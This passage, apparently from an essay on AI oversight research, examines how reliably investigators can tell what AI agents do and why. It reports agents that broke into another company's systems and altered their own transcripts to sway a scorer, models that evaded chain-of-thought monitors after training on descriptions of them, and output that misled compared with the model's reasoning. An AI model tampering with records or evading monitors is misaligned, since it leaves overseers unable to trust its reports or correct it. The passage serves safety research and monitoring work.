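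Agents may also tamper with the transcripts that investigators rely on. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful edits.

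Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

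Training can also teach a model to avoid scrutiny. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a roundup of research from 2026, reports that models evaded chain-of-thought monitors after training on data that described the monitors.

Asking an agent to explain its action is convenient, but the answer depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often answered yes and still attacked when they resumed the task. Only three models showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

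A question can also introduce an idea that played no part in the original decision. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned that its behaviour might be under test in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of its behaviour. It may have suspected this all along without writing it down, or the question may have prompted it to consider the possibility for the first time.

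The answers often contained poor arguments as well. One of the most common was that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had been random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

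An agent's statements to people can also differ from its reasoning. In an earlier test of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading when compared with its chain of thought.

### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to examine the numbers inside the model's neural network, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate activations into text. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation:

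h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. To do this well, the pair needs a description that carries information about the activation, but the description doesn't have to be true in the ordinary sense. For example, the two copies could develop a code in which "the user is a nurse" means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

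The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't write this. The researchers supported their case studies with other methods. If other models do the same, researchers who check only written reasoning will underestimate how often models suspect they are being tested.

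The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words. They call this work preliminary. A reader who saw a spurious word beside an agent's action could mistake it for a reason for the action.

Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Outside investigators may not be able to use them. Henry reports that METR couldn't run the main model involved in the Hugging Face case, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

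### What a quoted passage can do to a rate

Järviniemi and colleagues quote Mythos 5 concluding during one simulated exercise that the code-sharing site it had reached was fake: "IT. IS. NOT. REAL. GITHUB." They also quote it concluding just as firmly that the site was real. Either quotation alone would give a misleading impression of how the model usually reasons. The rates reported beside them show that Mythos 5 more often stated that online services were real than that they were simulated. In fewer than 10% of runs, it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

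According to the captions, the researchers picked these quotations for clarity from a few random examples that the classifier had flagged. Most video summaries include less information about how their clips were chosen. But every flagged example contains the behaviour in question, so even a random selection can't show how common it is.

People sometimes choose a case because it is dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that a test involving blackmail was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid case can make someone take a risk seriously for the first time, but it may also make the behaviour seem more common than it is, even if the true rate is printed beside it.

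Järviniemi and colleagues tested models, not readers, so their study can't show whether this happens. An experiment could give three groups of readers the same report with a rate of 1%. One group would see no quotation, another a plain description of a case, and the third a dramatic passage from the same case. Researchers would then ask everyone how many of the next 100 runs they expected to contain the behaviour. They would also ask why the agent had acted that way in a run the report didn't describe, and count how many people recognised that they couldn't tell.
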